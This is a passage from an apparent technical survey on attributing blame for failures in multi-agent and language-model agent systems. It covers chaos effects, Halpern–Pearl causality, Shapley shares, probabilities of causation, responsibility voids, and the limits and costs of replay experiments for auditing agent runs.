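Chaos also affects claims about policies. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) examines how an agent's total reward changes when its policy changes slightly. The total is discounted, so each step counts γ times as much as the one before. Differences between two nearby runs grow by a factor of e^λ per step while their weight shrinks by a factor of γ. If λ is greater than −ln γ, the differences grow faster than their weight shrinks, and a graph of the total reward against the policy's settings can be a fractal, so jagged at every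 scale that it has no slope. With the common choice of γ = 0.99, growth of about 1% per step is enough.

Wang and colleagues proved a limit on how jagged the graph can be. Changing a setting by δ alters the total by at most a constant times δ^α, where α = −ln γ / λ. On a smooth graph, a change a hundred times smaller has an effect about a hundred times smaller. For the acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum known for its chaotic motion, they estimated α at about 0.43, so a change a hundred times smaller reduces the limit on the effect only about sevenfold.

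In the experiments, the acrobot's graph grew rougher as γ rose and had no visible slope at 0.99. The hopping robot's graph was almost a straight line at 0.8 and completely jagged at 0.99. The graph for an inverted pendulum, the non-chaotic comparison, was smooth at the point tested. The condition on λ does not guarantee a fractal, because a cost that is the same in every state gives a smooth graph in any system.

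A strict fractal requires an endless run. Wang and colleagues note that the slope exists if the run is finite and the system itself changes smoothly. But *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows that the slope can be too large to be useful. To calculate the effect of an early change, a program multiplies the change's effect on the next step by that step's effect on the one after, and so on to the end. If each step increases a difference by 10%, 100 steps multiply it by almost 14,000.

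The researchers' main test used a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. With all randomness fixed, the loss, which measures how badly the robot performs, varied smoothly with the policy over short runs and erratically over longer ones. When they averaged the loss from an eight-step run over many random draws, it became much smoother, but the variance of the slopes calculated link by link still grew exponentially with the length of the run. Training on those slopes over 400 steps failed completely, while a standard method that does not trace effects through the simulator did much better.

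Metz and colleagues found a similar contrast when they simulated disks packing into a box. The final energy varied greatly between random starting arrangements, especially when some of the disks were small, but the average energy changed smoothly with disk size. This is a reason for incident reviewers to be wary of a long causal chain, even if each link looks well supported. The estimated effect of the first link depends on the product of all the others, so small errors in each of them multiply. Comparing the outcomes of many whole runs avoids that product.

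### Why almost everything becomes a but-for cause

The doubling map shows how chaos affects the but-for test. Suppose the number represents the state of a market, and the market crashes if the number is above 0.9 at step 30. If all starting numbers are equally likely, the chance of a crash is 10%. If someone then adds a random amount smaller than a millionth to the starting number, the chance is still 10%.

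Thirty doublings multiply the added amount about a billion times, so the final number has practically no relation to what it would have been without the addition. About nine in ten of the crashes that follow the addition would not have happened without it. The addition is therefore a but-for cause of those crashes, even though it does not make crashes more likely.

The same is true of every other disturbance of that size at the start. About nine in ten early events were but-for causes of the crash, including ones nobody would think to investigate, so showing that one early order was a but-for cause hardly distinguishes it from the rest. It is just as easy to show that an early event prevented a crash, since the same kinds of events did so on other days.

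Whether an early disturbance counts as a but-for cause depends on how the reviewer describes the outcome. If the outcome is the exact number at step 30, practically every early disturbance is a but-for cause. If it is "above 0.9," about 90% are. If it is "between 0 and 1," none are, because the number would have been in that range anyway. The but-for test is more informative for actions in the last few steps before the outcome, because small disturbances have had no time to grow and most of them fail the test.

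### Estimating the chance of a kind of outcome

Chaotic systems are still partly predictable. Weather forecasters cannot predict the exact weather ten days ahead, but they can run a model dozens of times from slightly different starting conditions and count how many runs produce a storm. Such a set of runs, called an ensemble, can show how an action changes the probability of a class of outcomes, even when the course of each run is unpredictable.

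Distributional reinforcement learning learns the probability of each return that may follow an action, instead of only the average return. This matters when one of two nearly identical states leads to success and the other to failure, because the average describes neither outcome. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) gives conditions under which this approach works.

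The paper compares two upper bounds on the effect of a small change in the starting state. For a single run, the bound grows exponentially with the run's length. If each step can double a difference, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and rewards change one for one with the state, then the bound on the change in return over 50 steps is about 7 trillion times the original difference. In practice, the return stays within its possible range. For the distribution of returns, the bound depends on how much the probabilities of the next state shift. If they shift only as far as the starting state did, the bound is 1 / (1 − 0.9), or 10 times the original difference, regardless of the run's length.

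The second limit requires randomness in the system, such as noise in its sensors or environment. Without randomness, each state leads to exactly one next state, so the two limits coincide and the advantage disappears. This happens in an exact replay with all randomness fixed, but live markets and computer systems have plenty of noise.

The practical gains were modest. Rudd-Jones and colleagues compared a distributional method with its ordinary counterpart on four chaotic tasks. The two methods differed little on the two tasks where the agent learned to suppress the chaos, but the distributional method showed a clearer benefit on the two where the agent had to navigate a chaotic flow. A third method, which neither learns distributions nor was designed for chaos, learned about five times as fast as either. The theory therefore supports estimating probabilities in chaotic systems more strongly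 than it supports training agents this way.

### Two approaches from climate science

Climate scientists face a version of the reviewer's question after every disaster: did human emissions cause this heatwave? The most common approach is to compare probabilities. Researchers simulate the climate many times with human influence and many times without it, and count how often a heatwave at least as severe occurs. If the probabilities are P₁ with the influence and P₀ without it, they report the ratio P₁/P₀ or the fraction of attributable risk:

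FAR = 1 − P₀/P₁

In an early example, Stott, Stone and Allen concluded in 2004 that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of a European summer as extreme as that of 2003.

In the storyline approach, which Trenberth, Fasullo and Shepherd advocated in 2015, researchers take the weather pattern that occurred as given and ask how much worse climate change made its effects. They therefore don't have to estimate how emissions affect the winds, which climate models simulate less reliably than temperature or moisture.

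The two approaches can seem to conflict. After heavy rain flooded parts of Colorado in September 2013, Hoerling and colleagues found no evidence that climate change had made such rain more likely there. Pall and colleagues later took that week's large-scale weather as given and estimated that human influence had made the rain about 30% heavier. The studies used different models, but both can be right because warming can make a particular kind of storm wetter without making it more common.

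Both approaches also apply to the shop's outage. The first requires a realistic simulator of the shop, including its other agents. Suppose engineers simulate 1,000 busy evenings with each retry limit and get 60 outages with the new limit and 20 with the old one. The new limit tripled the risk, so the FAR is two-thirds. As with the fund's sell orders, this is only the lowest possible chance that the new limit was a but-for cause of a given outage. If outages were a hundred times rarer, 1,000 evenings would usually produce none or one, too few for a useful comparison.

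To build a storyline, the engineers would hold that evening's customers and the restart fixed and change only the retry limit. They might find that under the old limit the backlog would have cleared in four minutes. That answer is more useful to the people who have to explain what happened that evening, and it needs far fewer runs. But it leaves out any effect the limit had on the conditions they held fixed. If extra retries also helped to fill the service's memory, the new limit made the restart more likely, and the storyline would understate the new limit's effect.

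The comparison with climate is limited, however, because greenhouse gases keep acting on the weather for decades, while an agent's action may be over in a second. In the doubling map, a brief disturbance doesn't change the probability of a crash 30 steps later, so even a perfect ensemble would show no effect to attribute to it. An agent's policy is more like a greenhouse gas because it acts on every run. A single action is too if it leaves a lasting change, such as the new retry limit. A brief action can also have a lasting effect if it pushes the system into a self-sustaining state, as the restart did when it set off the retries.

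## Theory: dividing an outcome among interacting actions

The restart set off the retries only because another agent had just raised the retry limit. Simulations can estimate what each action changed, but a reviewer who wants to divide the outage between the two actions also needs a rule for doing so. Philosophers, computer scientists and game theorists have proposed several rules, which give different answers.

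### Where the but-for test fails

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) uses a forest fire to show two of the difficulties. Suppose the wood is so wet that it takes both a lightning strike and a dropped match to set it alight. The but-for test correctly identifies each of these joint causes as a cause, but it attributes the whole fire to each of them.

If the wood is dry, either the lightning or the match would be enough to burn the forest. In this case, called overdetermination, neither is a but-for cause, because the other would have burned the forest anyway.

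In pre-emption, one cause produces an outcome before another can. Suppose one agent deletes a customer database at 8:00, and another agent has already scheduled a command to delete it at 8:01. The 8:00 command deleted the database, but it is not a but-for cause of the database's absence at 8:02, because the 8:01 command would have deleted it anyway.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of "actual cause" to handle such cases. They published it in 2001 and updated it in 2005, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. To apply the 2015 version, a reviewer first builds a model. It consists of variables, such as "the 8:00 command ran", and equations that show how each variable depends on the others. An action is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

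1. The action and the outcome both happened.
2. The outcome would not have happened if the action had been different and some set of other variables had kept the values they actually had. The set can be empty.
3. The proposed cause contains nothing superfluous. Dropping a match and sneezing is not a cause of the fire, because dropping the match is enough.

With an empty set, the second condition is the ordinary but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause.

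In the database example, the model must include a variable for whether the 8:01 command deleted anything. It deleted nothing, because the database was already gone. If the reviewer keeps that fact fixed and removes the 8:00 command, the database survives, so the 8:00 command is a cause. Removing the 8:01 command makes no difference, no matter what else the reviewer keeps fixed, so it is not a cause.

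In the dry forest, the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is only part of it. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, each is a cause by itself, because the reviewer may also imagine other variables with values they did not have.

Halpern shows that whether an action counts as a cause can depend on a threshold. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a cause. If it takes 50, only the two together are the cause under the 2015 version. If it takes 80, A is the only cause and B is not part of any cause, although Halpern notes that the law would typically count B as a contributor. The same question arises when two agents overload one server.

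The answer also depends on the model. If it has no variable for whether the 8:01 command deleted anything, the two commands are interchangeable. Halpern sees this dependence as an advantage, because people can then argue about which model describes the world better. In one extension, the modeller ranks situations by how normal they are and ignores far-fetched alternatives, which explains why people blame the match for a fire and not the oxygen. But Halpern concedes that a modeller could defeat any causal claim by choosing a suitable ranking.

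These models do not allow two variables to affect each other, so they cannot represent a closed loop directly. A reviewer can instead give each moment its own variables, so that failures at 8:01 affect retries at 8:02, which affect failures at 8:03, but a whole evening may then need thousands of variables. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single action is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large model.

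### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a number:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

An action's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that action alone. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every vote in the majority is already decisive, so each of those six voters has a degree of 1.

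These numbers measure how close an action came to being decisive. They are not shares, because they add up to 11/6 in the first vote and 6 in the second, rather than 1. The lightning and the match each get 1 in the wet forest and 1/2 in the dry one.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility someone should expect given what they know. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A reviewer can also calculate blame from what someone should have known. That would matter in the shop's outage if the agent that restarted the service could have looked up the new retry limit but did not.

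Halpern also considers an alternative formula, 1/2ᴺ, which would give each voter in the 11–0 vote a responsibility of 1/32. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the original formula roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. But Halpern cites later research in which people also considered how many different ways an action could have become decisive. Neither formula accounts for intentions, which Chockler and Halpern consider necessary for moral judgements.

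### The outage in numbers

Suppose the shop's engineers have a realistic simulator and use it to estimate the probability of an outage on a busy evening:

| Actions | Probability of an outage |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.02 |
| Restart alone | 0.05 |
| Retry change alone | 0.06 |
| Both | 0.60 |

Together, the two actions raise the probability by 0.58. Without the restart it would fall from 0.60 to 0.06, so the restart's but-for effect is 0.54. Without the retry change it would fall to 0.05, an effect of 0.55. The two effects add up to 1.09, far more than the total, because both include the part that arises only when the actions combine:

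0.60 − 0.05 − 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.51

The Shapley value avoids this double counting by averaging what each action adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

restart: ½ × (0.05 − 0.02) + ½ × (0.60 − 0.06) = 0.285

retry change: ½ × (0.06 − 0.02) + ½ × (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.295

These add up to 0.58. Each action gets the effect it has by itself, 0.03 or 0.04, plus half of the 0.51.

The case for this rule rests on a theorem that Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, apply to teams of agents. The Shapley value is the only rule with all three of these properties:

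- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total.
- **Symmetry:** two actions that always add the same amount get the same share.
- **Contribution monotonicity:** an action's share depends only on what it adds to each combination of the others, and the share never falls when those amounts rise.

The equal split comes from symmetry. The 0.51 needs both actions, so the numbers give no reason to assign more of it to one than to the other, and the rule treats them alike. This is a reasonable convention, but no experiment could show that the restart produced half of the 0.51 and not a third. Other rules also divide the whole 0.58:

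| Rule | Restart | Retry change |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.285 | 0.295 |
| Divide the 0.51 in proportion to the separate effects | 0.249 | 0.331 |
| Add the actions in the order they happened | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Add them in the opposite order | 0.03 | 0.55 |

Even the Shapley value depends on how the log lists the actions. Suppose the agent raised the retry limit with two commands, and neither has any effect without the other. If the engineers treat them as separate actions, the restart's share falls from 0.285 to 0.20 and the two commands get 0.19 each, even though the events are the same. Engineers can replay runs to get better probabilities for the calculation, but they still have to choose which rule to use and what counts as one action.

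The Shapley value also doesn't distinguish between cases that call for different prevention. In both forests, it assigns half of the fire to the lightning and half to the match, but removing just one of them would have saved only the wet forest.

### How likely an action was a but-for cause

All of these shares divide a change in probability across many evenings. A reviewer may instead want to know the probability that the restart was a but-for cause of the outage that happened. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) calls this the probability of necessity (PN). It is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the action, given that both occurred.

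Suppose an experimenter randomises the action, and the outcome follows at a rate of p₁ with the action and p₀ without it. Then:

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

With rates of 0.6 and 0.3, PN lies between 0.5 and 1. As with the fund's sell orders, the range is wide because the action may prevent some outages as well as cause others, and the rates show only the net effect.

A larger experiment would not narrow the range. If the action never prevents an outage, PN equals the lower limit, but the rates alone are not enough to confirm that assumption.

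Additional measurements of each case can narrow the limits on PN, as Kuroki (2012) shows in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. Suppose half of the evenings are busy. On busy evenings the outage rate is 0.9 with the action and 0.6 without it, and on quiet evenings it is 0.3 and 0. The overall rates are still 0.6 and 0.3, but PN is now between 0.33 and 0.44 for an outage on a busy evening and 1 for an outage on a quiet evening. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that even incomplete knowledge of which variables affect which can narrow the limits.

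Tian and Pearl also show that we can learn more from ordinary logs and an experiment together than from either alone. Suppose the logs cover 100 evenings. The agent acted on 40 of them, 30 of which ended in an outage, and there were 25 outages on the other 60. An experiment on comparable evenings shows that 30 outages per 100 evenings would occur if the agent never acted. The 25 outages on evenings when it did nothing would still have happened, which leaves 5 for the evenings when it acted. So at least 25 of the 30 outages that followed the action would not have happened without it, and PN is at least 0.83.

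The answer is much clearer for the fictional outage. If the simulator is right, the restart's PN is between 0.9 and 1 with the new retry limit in place, and the retry change's PN is between 0.92 and 1 with the restart in place. The chance that both were but-for causes is then at least 0.82. The engineers can therefore be fairly confident that avoiding either action alone would have prevented this outage, even though no fact determines how much of the outage is due to each.

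### When agents respond to one another

The engineers can switch each action on or off separately in the simulator, but in a live system, changing one agent's action also changes what the other agents do next. Three papers by Triantafyllou and co-authors study this problem.

The 2021 paper deals with policies. It compares a team's average performance with the best the team could have achieved and divides the shortfall among the agents. Some desirable properties of such a division conflict. For example, a rule can't always assign the whole shortfall without blaming an agent for more than it could have fixed alone. Suppose two agents use an outdated message format, and the shop can take payments only if both switch to a new one. Neither agent can improve anything alone, so limiting blame to what each could have fixed gives both of them zero and leaves the whole shortfall unassigned.

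The Shapley value accounts for the whole shortfall, but Triantafyllou and colleagues show that it can assign an agent more blame when the agent's action improves the result. Suppose one of a shop's agents can use an old payment system, which handles 2,000 payments an hour, or a new one, which handles 10,000 if a second agent configures it correctly. The second agent has made a mistake, so the new system handles none. If the first agent uses the new system, its Shapley share of the 10,000 lost payments is 1,000. If it switches to the old system, the shop takes 2,000 more payments, but the agent's share of the blame rises to 4,000 because the shop would now lose payments even if the second agent corrected its mistake.

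The paper proposes a rule that avoids this perverse incentive but leaves some of the shortfall unassigned. It also proposes that an agent should not get more blame just because reviewers are unsure about the agents' policies. In simulations, the rules that assigned more total blame were typically less robust to this uncertainty.

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) examines single runs in which each agent has only partial information. One of its examples shows a weakness in the Halpern–Pearl definition. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If the reviewer keeps the assassin's choice of the wine fixed, the victim would have survived had the bodyguard put the antidote in the wine, so the bodyguard's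 choice counts as a cause. But the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink had no antidote, so the victim would have died anyway.

This matters in any closed loop, because keeping another agent's action fixed assumes that the agent would not have responded to the change. The paper's own definition excludes the bodyguard's choice as superfluous, because changing the assassin's choice alone would have saved the victim. The definition also limits a cause to actions that agents took on information that would have been the same in the altered run.

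The researchers tested the definitions on a card game in which two agents play as a team. In one short game that ended in a draw, their definition found 19 combinations of a cause and the circumstances that made it a cause. In half of the games of a longer version, with 12 actions per game, the Halpern–Pearl definition included at least two actions that failed the information test. The maximum total change in the agents' degrees of responsibility after correcting for such problems ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the formula. The researchers knew every policy and every chance event, which an incident reviewer rarely does.

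*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) examines how an action produced its effect. In a simulated hospital, an AI agent recommends sepsis treatments and a clinician can override them. In one run the treatment failed, and the researchers estimated an 82% chance that it would have succeeded if the clinician had overridden a particular recommendation. They attributed 45.6% of the override's effect to how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards, and 54.4% to the change in the patient's condition.

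They then used the Shapley value to divide the agents' part between the AI and the clinician. They could not measure the effect through each agent separately, because across 8,728 alternative actions the two effects did not add up to the joint effect, with discrepancies of up to 95%. The method could help judge foresight. If the clinician could have predicted the patient's response but not the AI's, the paper suggests assigning the clinician 73.5% of the blame for that decision.

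Such figures are less certain than they look. Many models reproduce the same observed frequencies but predict different results for what would have happened in a particular run. The results of both the card-game and hospital studies therefore depended on an assumption about how chance would have played out after a different action. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice, and suggest reporting a range instead of a single figure.

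### Many hands and responsibility voids

Even a complete causal account would leave open who is morally responsible. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for the results. Thompson argued that individuals are responsible if their acts or omissions contributed to the outcome and neither ignorance nor compulsion excuses them. He rejected blaming only whoever is in charge or only the group.

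The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees argued in 2011 that committees can produce responsibility voids, outcomes for which no member is individually responsible. How often this happens depends partly on what counts as a contribution. Under the but-for test, no single voter contributes to an 11–0 result, so every such vote would produce a void.

Braham and van Hees use a weaker test from legal theory, under which an action contributes to an outcome if it is a necessary part of some set of actual events sufficient for that outcome. Any six of the 11 votes are sufficient and any five are not, so every voter contributed. Halpern objects that the test does not define "sufficient" and has trouble with pre-emption. But if something like it is right, overdetermination alone does not create a void.

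Suppose a different team runs each of the shop's two agents, and each team approved a sensible rule. Both agents' actions contributed to the outage, but both teams are excused because neither could have known what the other's agent was doing.

One reply is to look further back, to the decision to let two agents change the same service without sharing information. Thompson's later work emphasises the responsibility of those who design organisations. However, many people may have shaped that decision too, each with a good excuse, in which case there is a responsibility void there as well.

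The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 2007 for holding the organisation responsible as well as the individuals in it, because people could otherwise avoid blame by acting through a group. Individuals would remain responsible, so they could not hide behind the group as Thompson feared they would. On this view, the shop would be responsible for the outage even if both teams had a good excuse.

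## Replay experiments with AI agents

The probabilities for the shop's outage came from an imaginary simulator. But many language-model agents work in software that engineers can copy and restart, so researchers can measure an action's effect experimentally, usually through replay.

### The procedure

Replay experiments make the comparison that Zhang's survey describes. The experimenter restores the state just before an action, runs the same agent from there many times with the original action and many times with a different one, and compares the success rates. The different action can be one the experimenter specifies or a new sample from the agent's policy.

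Replacing the action compares it with one alternative, while resampling it from the agent's policy compares it with the agent's usual behaviour in that state. In the second case, the difference in outcomes estimates the action's advantage.

Rerunning a whole task is a poor substitute for replaying its recorded steps up to a chosen point and running the agents live from there. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) notes that full reruns are costly and hard to interpret, because a run may change course for reasons unrelated to the change under test. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 536 failed web tasks. Full reruns reproduced the same failure 68% of the time, and replay reproduced it 81% of the time. Even with replay, only 52% of the failures recurred in all three attempts.

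### Why the original action has to run again

A recorded failure is only one possible outcome of an action. If the agent took the same action again from the same state, it might succeed, because its later choices could be different. Comparing a new action with the recorded failure would credit the new action with successes that the original action might also have led to by chance.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured how large the error can be. Their agents do back-office work for a simulated online retailer, such as refunding late deliveries. The researchers took 62 failed runs, went back to a random step in each and repeated the agent's original action. The agent then completed the task 27.7% of the time. To correct for this, the researchers subtract the original action's success rate when they score any new action at the same step.

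The control can also show that a proposed change is harmful. In one run, a language model proposed a different refund amount, and all five continuations failed. With the original refund, three of five continuations succeeded, so the change probably made things worse. A comparison with only the recorded run, which also failed, would have suggested that the change made no difference.

Recovery rates vary too much for a standard correction to replace this control. Luan and colleagues found that full reruns fixed at most 6.9% of the failures they studied, even with up to three attempts at each.

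### Repairs and causes

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser test. A language model proposes three corrections for a step in a failed run, and the step counts as responsible if any of them leads to success. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%). The repair rate ranged from 21.9% on hard web-search questions to 52.4% on school maths problems, and was 41.2% on programming problems. A simpler method, in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answer, repaired 80.3% of the programming failures but made larger edits.

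These results are better evidence about whether failures can be repaired than about what caused them. Bonagiri and colleagues do not describe rerunning the original step as a control. Suppose an agent would recover 20% of the time whatever it did at a certain step. At least one of three attempts would then succeed 49% of the time, and in those cases the step would count as responsible even though it made no difference.

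The model that proposed the corrections had the right answer in its prompt, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without the answer, the repair rate on the web-search questions fell by 21 percentage points. For those questions and a set of medical browsing tasks, the researchers had another model predict whether the corrected run would succeed instead of executing the run. After checking 30 repairs from each set by hand, they lowered the two repair rates from 21.9% to 19.9% and from 44.5% to 38.4%.

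Even a well-controlled repair doesn't show where a failure began. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. An experimenter can rescue the run by making the agent read the policy or by correcting the refund. Both steps pass the but-for test, and replay gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

### Redrawing one step redraws the rest

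*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents an open-source tool that can resample an action, force a particular one, change a tool's result, edit the agent's history or switch to another model. Its basic test resamples one step, runs the agent forward from there and compares the failure rate with the outcome of the recorded run.

This comparison can make an irrelevant earlier step look as important as the decision that caused the outcome. Suppose a support agent writes a greeting, decides whether to give a refund, and then issues it. The agent wrongly decides to give the refund in 30% of cases, and did so in the recorded run. Redrawing the decision lowers the chance of a wrong refund from 100% to 30%. Redrawing the greeting has the same effect, because the agent then has to make the decision again. Redrawing the last step changes nothing, since the agent has already decided.

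Shah therefore looks for the point of commitment, the latest step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero, which in the example is the decision. This rule finds the last chance to rescue a run, but earlier steps may also be causes. In the shop's outage, it would select the restart, although the earlier retry change was very probably also a but-for cause. The result also depends on the number of replays, because with too few, the experimenter may miss a real effect at a late step and choose an earlier one.

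Rerunning the original action avoids the error more directly. If the experimenter keeps the original greeting and lets the agent continue, the agent gives a wrong refund 30% of the time, the same rate as after a new greeting, so the greeting's effect is zero. The decision's effect is still 70 percentage points, because the agent always gives the refund when the original decision is kept.

Neither approach divides an effect between steps that interact. Shah does this by estimating Shapley values, and tests the estimates on an artificial run with a known answer. The run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. It always fails when both steps are fixed at their failures and fails 9% of the time when both are redrawn, so the total effect is 0.91 and each step's share should be 0.455. Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45. Redrawing either step while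 the other stays wrong has an effect of 0.7, and the two effects add up to 1.4 rather than 0.91.

This shows that the calculation works when someone has set the true effects in advance. Shah reports no such accuracy test on real agents, whose true effects nobody knows.

### How well replay agrees with itself

Even without known answers, a researcher can check whether a second set of replays gives the same results as the first. Haiyue Zhang (not the author of the survey discussed earlier) did this in *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026), using ALFWorld, the set of text-based household tasks.

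Zhang took 43 recorded runs of a small open model and chose four turns in each, 172 in all. At each turn, the agent took its original action or one of four alternatives and then continued to the end. Each action had 16 continuations in one set and 16 more, with new random draws, in a second set:

43 runs × 4 turns × 5 actions × 16 continuations × 2 sets = 27,520 continuations

The effect of an action was its success rate minus the average success rate of the four alternatives. This table compares effects from the first set, using some or all of its continuations, with those from the full second set:

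| Continuations per action | Correlation (Pearson) | Rank correlation (Spearman) | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 13.6 points |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 | 9.2 points |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 | 7.1 points |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 | 5.6 points |

More continuations brought the estimated effects much closer together but barely improved agreement on the order of the turns. A few large effects can produce a high Pearson correlation, whereas the rank correlation depends on the order of all 172 turns. Many of the effects were probably so small that their order was due to chance. The rank correlation also has a wide 95% interval, from 0.134 to 0.517.

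Agreement was better within runs, and that agreement matters more to someone reviewing a single incident. The median rank correlation within a run was 0.600, but Zhang could calculate a correlation for only 29 of the 43 runs, because in the others all four turns had the same effect in at least one set. The 43 runs contain 258 pairs of turns, six per run. In 108 of these pairs, the two turns tied in at least one set. The two sets agreed on the order of 103 of the other 150 pairs, or 69%.

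Only three of the 172 effects were distinguishable from zero. The intervals were conservative, since each combined the outer limits of five separate intervals, but they were also wide, with a median width of 59 percentage points. Even the three exceptions may be due to chance, because intervals with a 5% error rate can exclude zero by chance in eight or nine cases out of 172.

Zhang then tried to rescue 30 failed runs by replacing one action in each. Zhang used a score to pick the turn, used a first set of replays to find the alternative that succeeded most often there, and tested that alternative in a second set. One score identified the turn where the model had been least confident in its action. Using this score, replacing the original action raised success from 1.7% to 10.2%, a gain of 8.54 points (interval 0.6 to 20.6).

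So changing the action helped, but using the score to choose which turn to change may not have. When Zhang chose the turns at random and picked alternatives in the same way, 6.9% of continuations succeeded. The score's advantage over random turns was only 3.33 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3. A second score, based on hindsight, had the same average gains, but it gave the same turn as the first in 23 of the 30 runs, so it adds little independent evidence. Zhang estimates that a test with about 80 failures would usually detect a true advantage of five points for these scores.

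In the audit, Zhang also compared a large language model's ratings of each step as good, neutral or bad with older replays that had at least three continuations per action. The median rank correlation within a run was 0.11, so the ratings were slightly informative. Fan and colleagues' step scores lacked this kind of check, and they came from a different judge with a finer scale.

Zhang's study covers one model with 7 billion parameters in one simulated environment. Its unresolved results leave room for useful gains, and Zhang does not claim that hindsight credit fails in general or that scores choose turns no better than chance. Zhang also does not treat the replays as the true effects or propose a new way to assign credit. A short training test was also inconclusive. After six updates, the agent solved 70 of 128 tasks with hindsight information and 72 without it.

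### What an experimenter may be unable to restore

Zhang's agent ran on a model that the experimenter controlled. Many agents use a model on a company's servers, and that model may answer the same request differently each time. This can happen even at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable next word. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

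Servers process several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added. This can cause a tiny rounding difference that changes one word, and the rest of the run may then go differently. An agent's next action can therefore depend on how busy the server was, which the agent's log doesn't record.

Engineers can remove this variation by fixing the order of the additions. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs from a small model 1,000 times, with about 61.5% overhead. The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running models, later reduced the overhead to about 34%. But *BlockLock* (2026) reports that current serving systems still do not provide reproducibility in practice. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026)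 adds that outputs can change with the type and number of processors.

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) repeated requests with the same random seed on a hosted model and on a server they controlled. The hosted model reproduced none of four answers, while the server reproduced all 34.

An experimenter estimating an average effect only needs restored runs to have the same probabilities as live ones. Finding out what would have happened in one particular run also requires chance to play out the same way after a different action. Shah leaves this problem open for language models. Once two runs contain different text, the same random draw selects from different possible words.

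A snapshot can also omit information that affects what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot behaved identically, but they diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The snapshots did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed. When the researchers restored that position too, every copy matched the live run.

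Comparing copies with each other or comparing final results would have missed this error. The final results never differed because the test program repeated failed calls until they worked. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no measured check of this kind in the replay methods they reviewed, which included Causal Agent Replay, CausalFlow and TraceElephant, a benchmark for failure attribution that tracks only three steps after each change.

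Real tools also make replay difficult, because experimenters can't undo a payment to repeat a run. Luan and colleagues' replay is valid only if the experimenter resets, isolates or restores everything outside the agent that affects the run. Shah's demonstrations use mock tools. Experimenters can use recorded responses up to the changed action, but after that the agent may make requests that aren't in the log.

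Other participants are even harder to restore. Suppose a fund replays a trading day without its sell order. The recorded prices reflect the order and other traders' responses to it. Keeping those prices would repeat the mistake in the poisoning example, where the reviewer kept the assassin's choice fixed. Letting the traders respond requires a model of each one's programs and holdings, most of which are private, and the result depends on how accurate those models are.

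### The cost of enough replays

Zhang's 27,520 continuations took 28 hours on one data-centre processor and about 639,000 calls to the model. That is a modest amount of computing, but the model was small and 16 continuations per action were too few to detect most effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 15%, an experimenter needs about 140 continuations of each action. Testing every step of a single 64-step incident against one alternative would therefore take almost 18,000 continuations. Canale and Soulis estimate that each test would need 10 to 100 times as much computing with a leading model as with the small ones they used.

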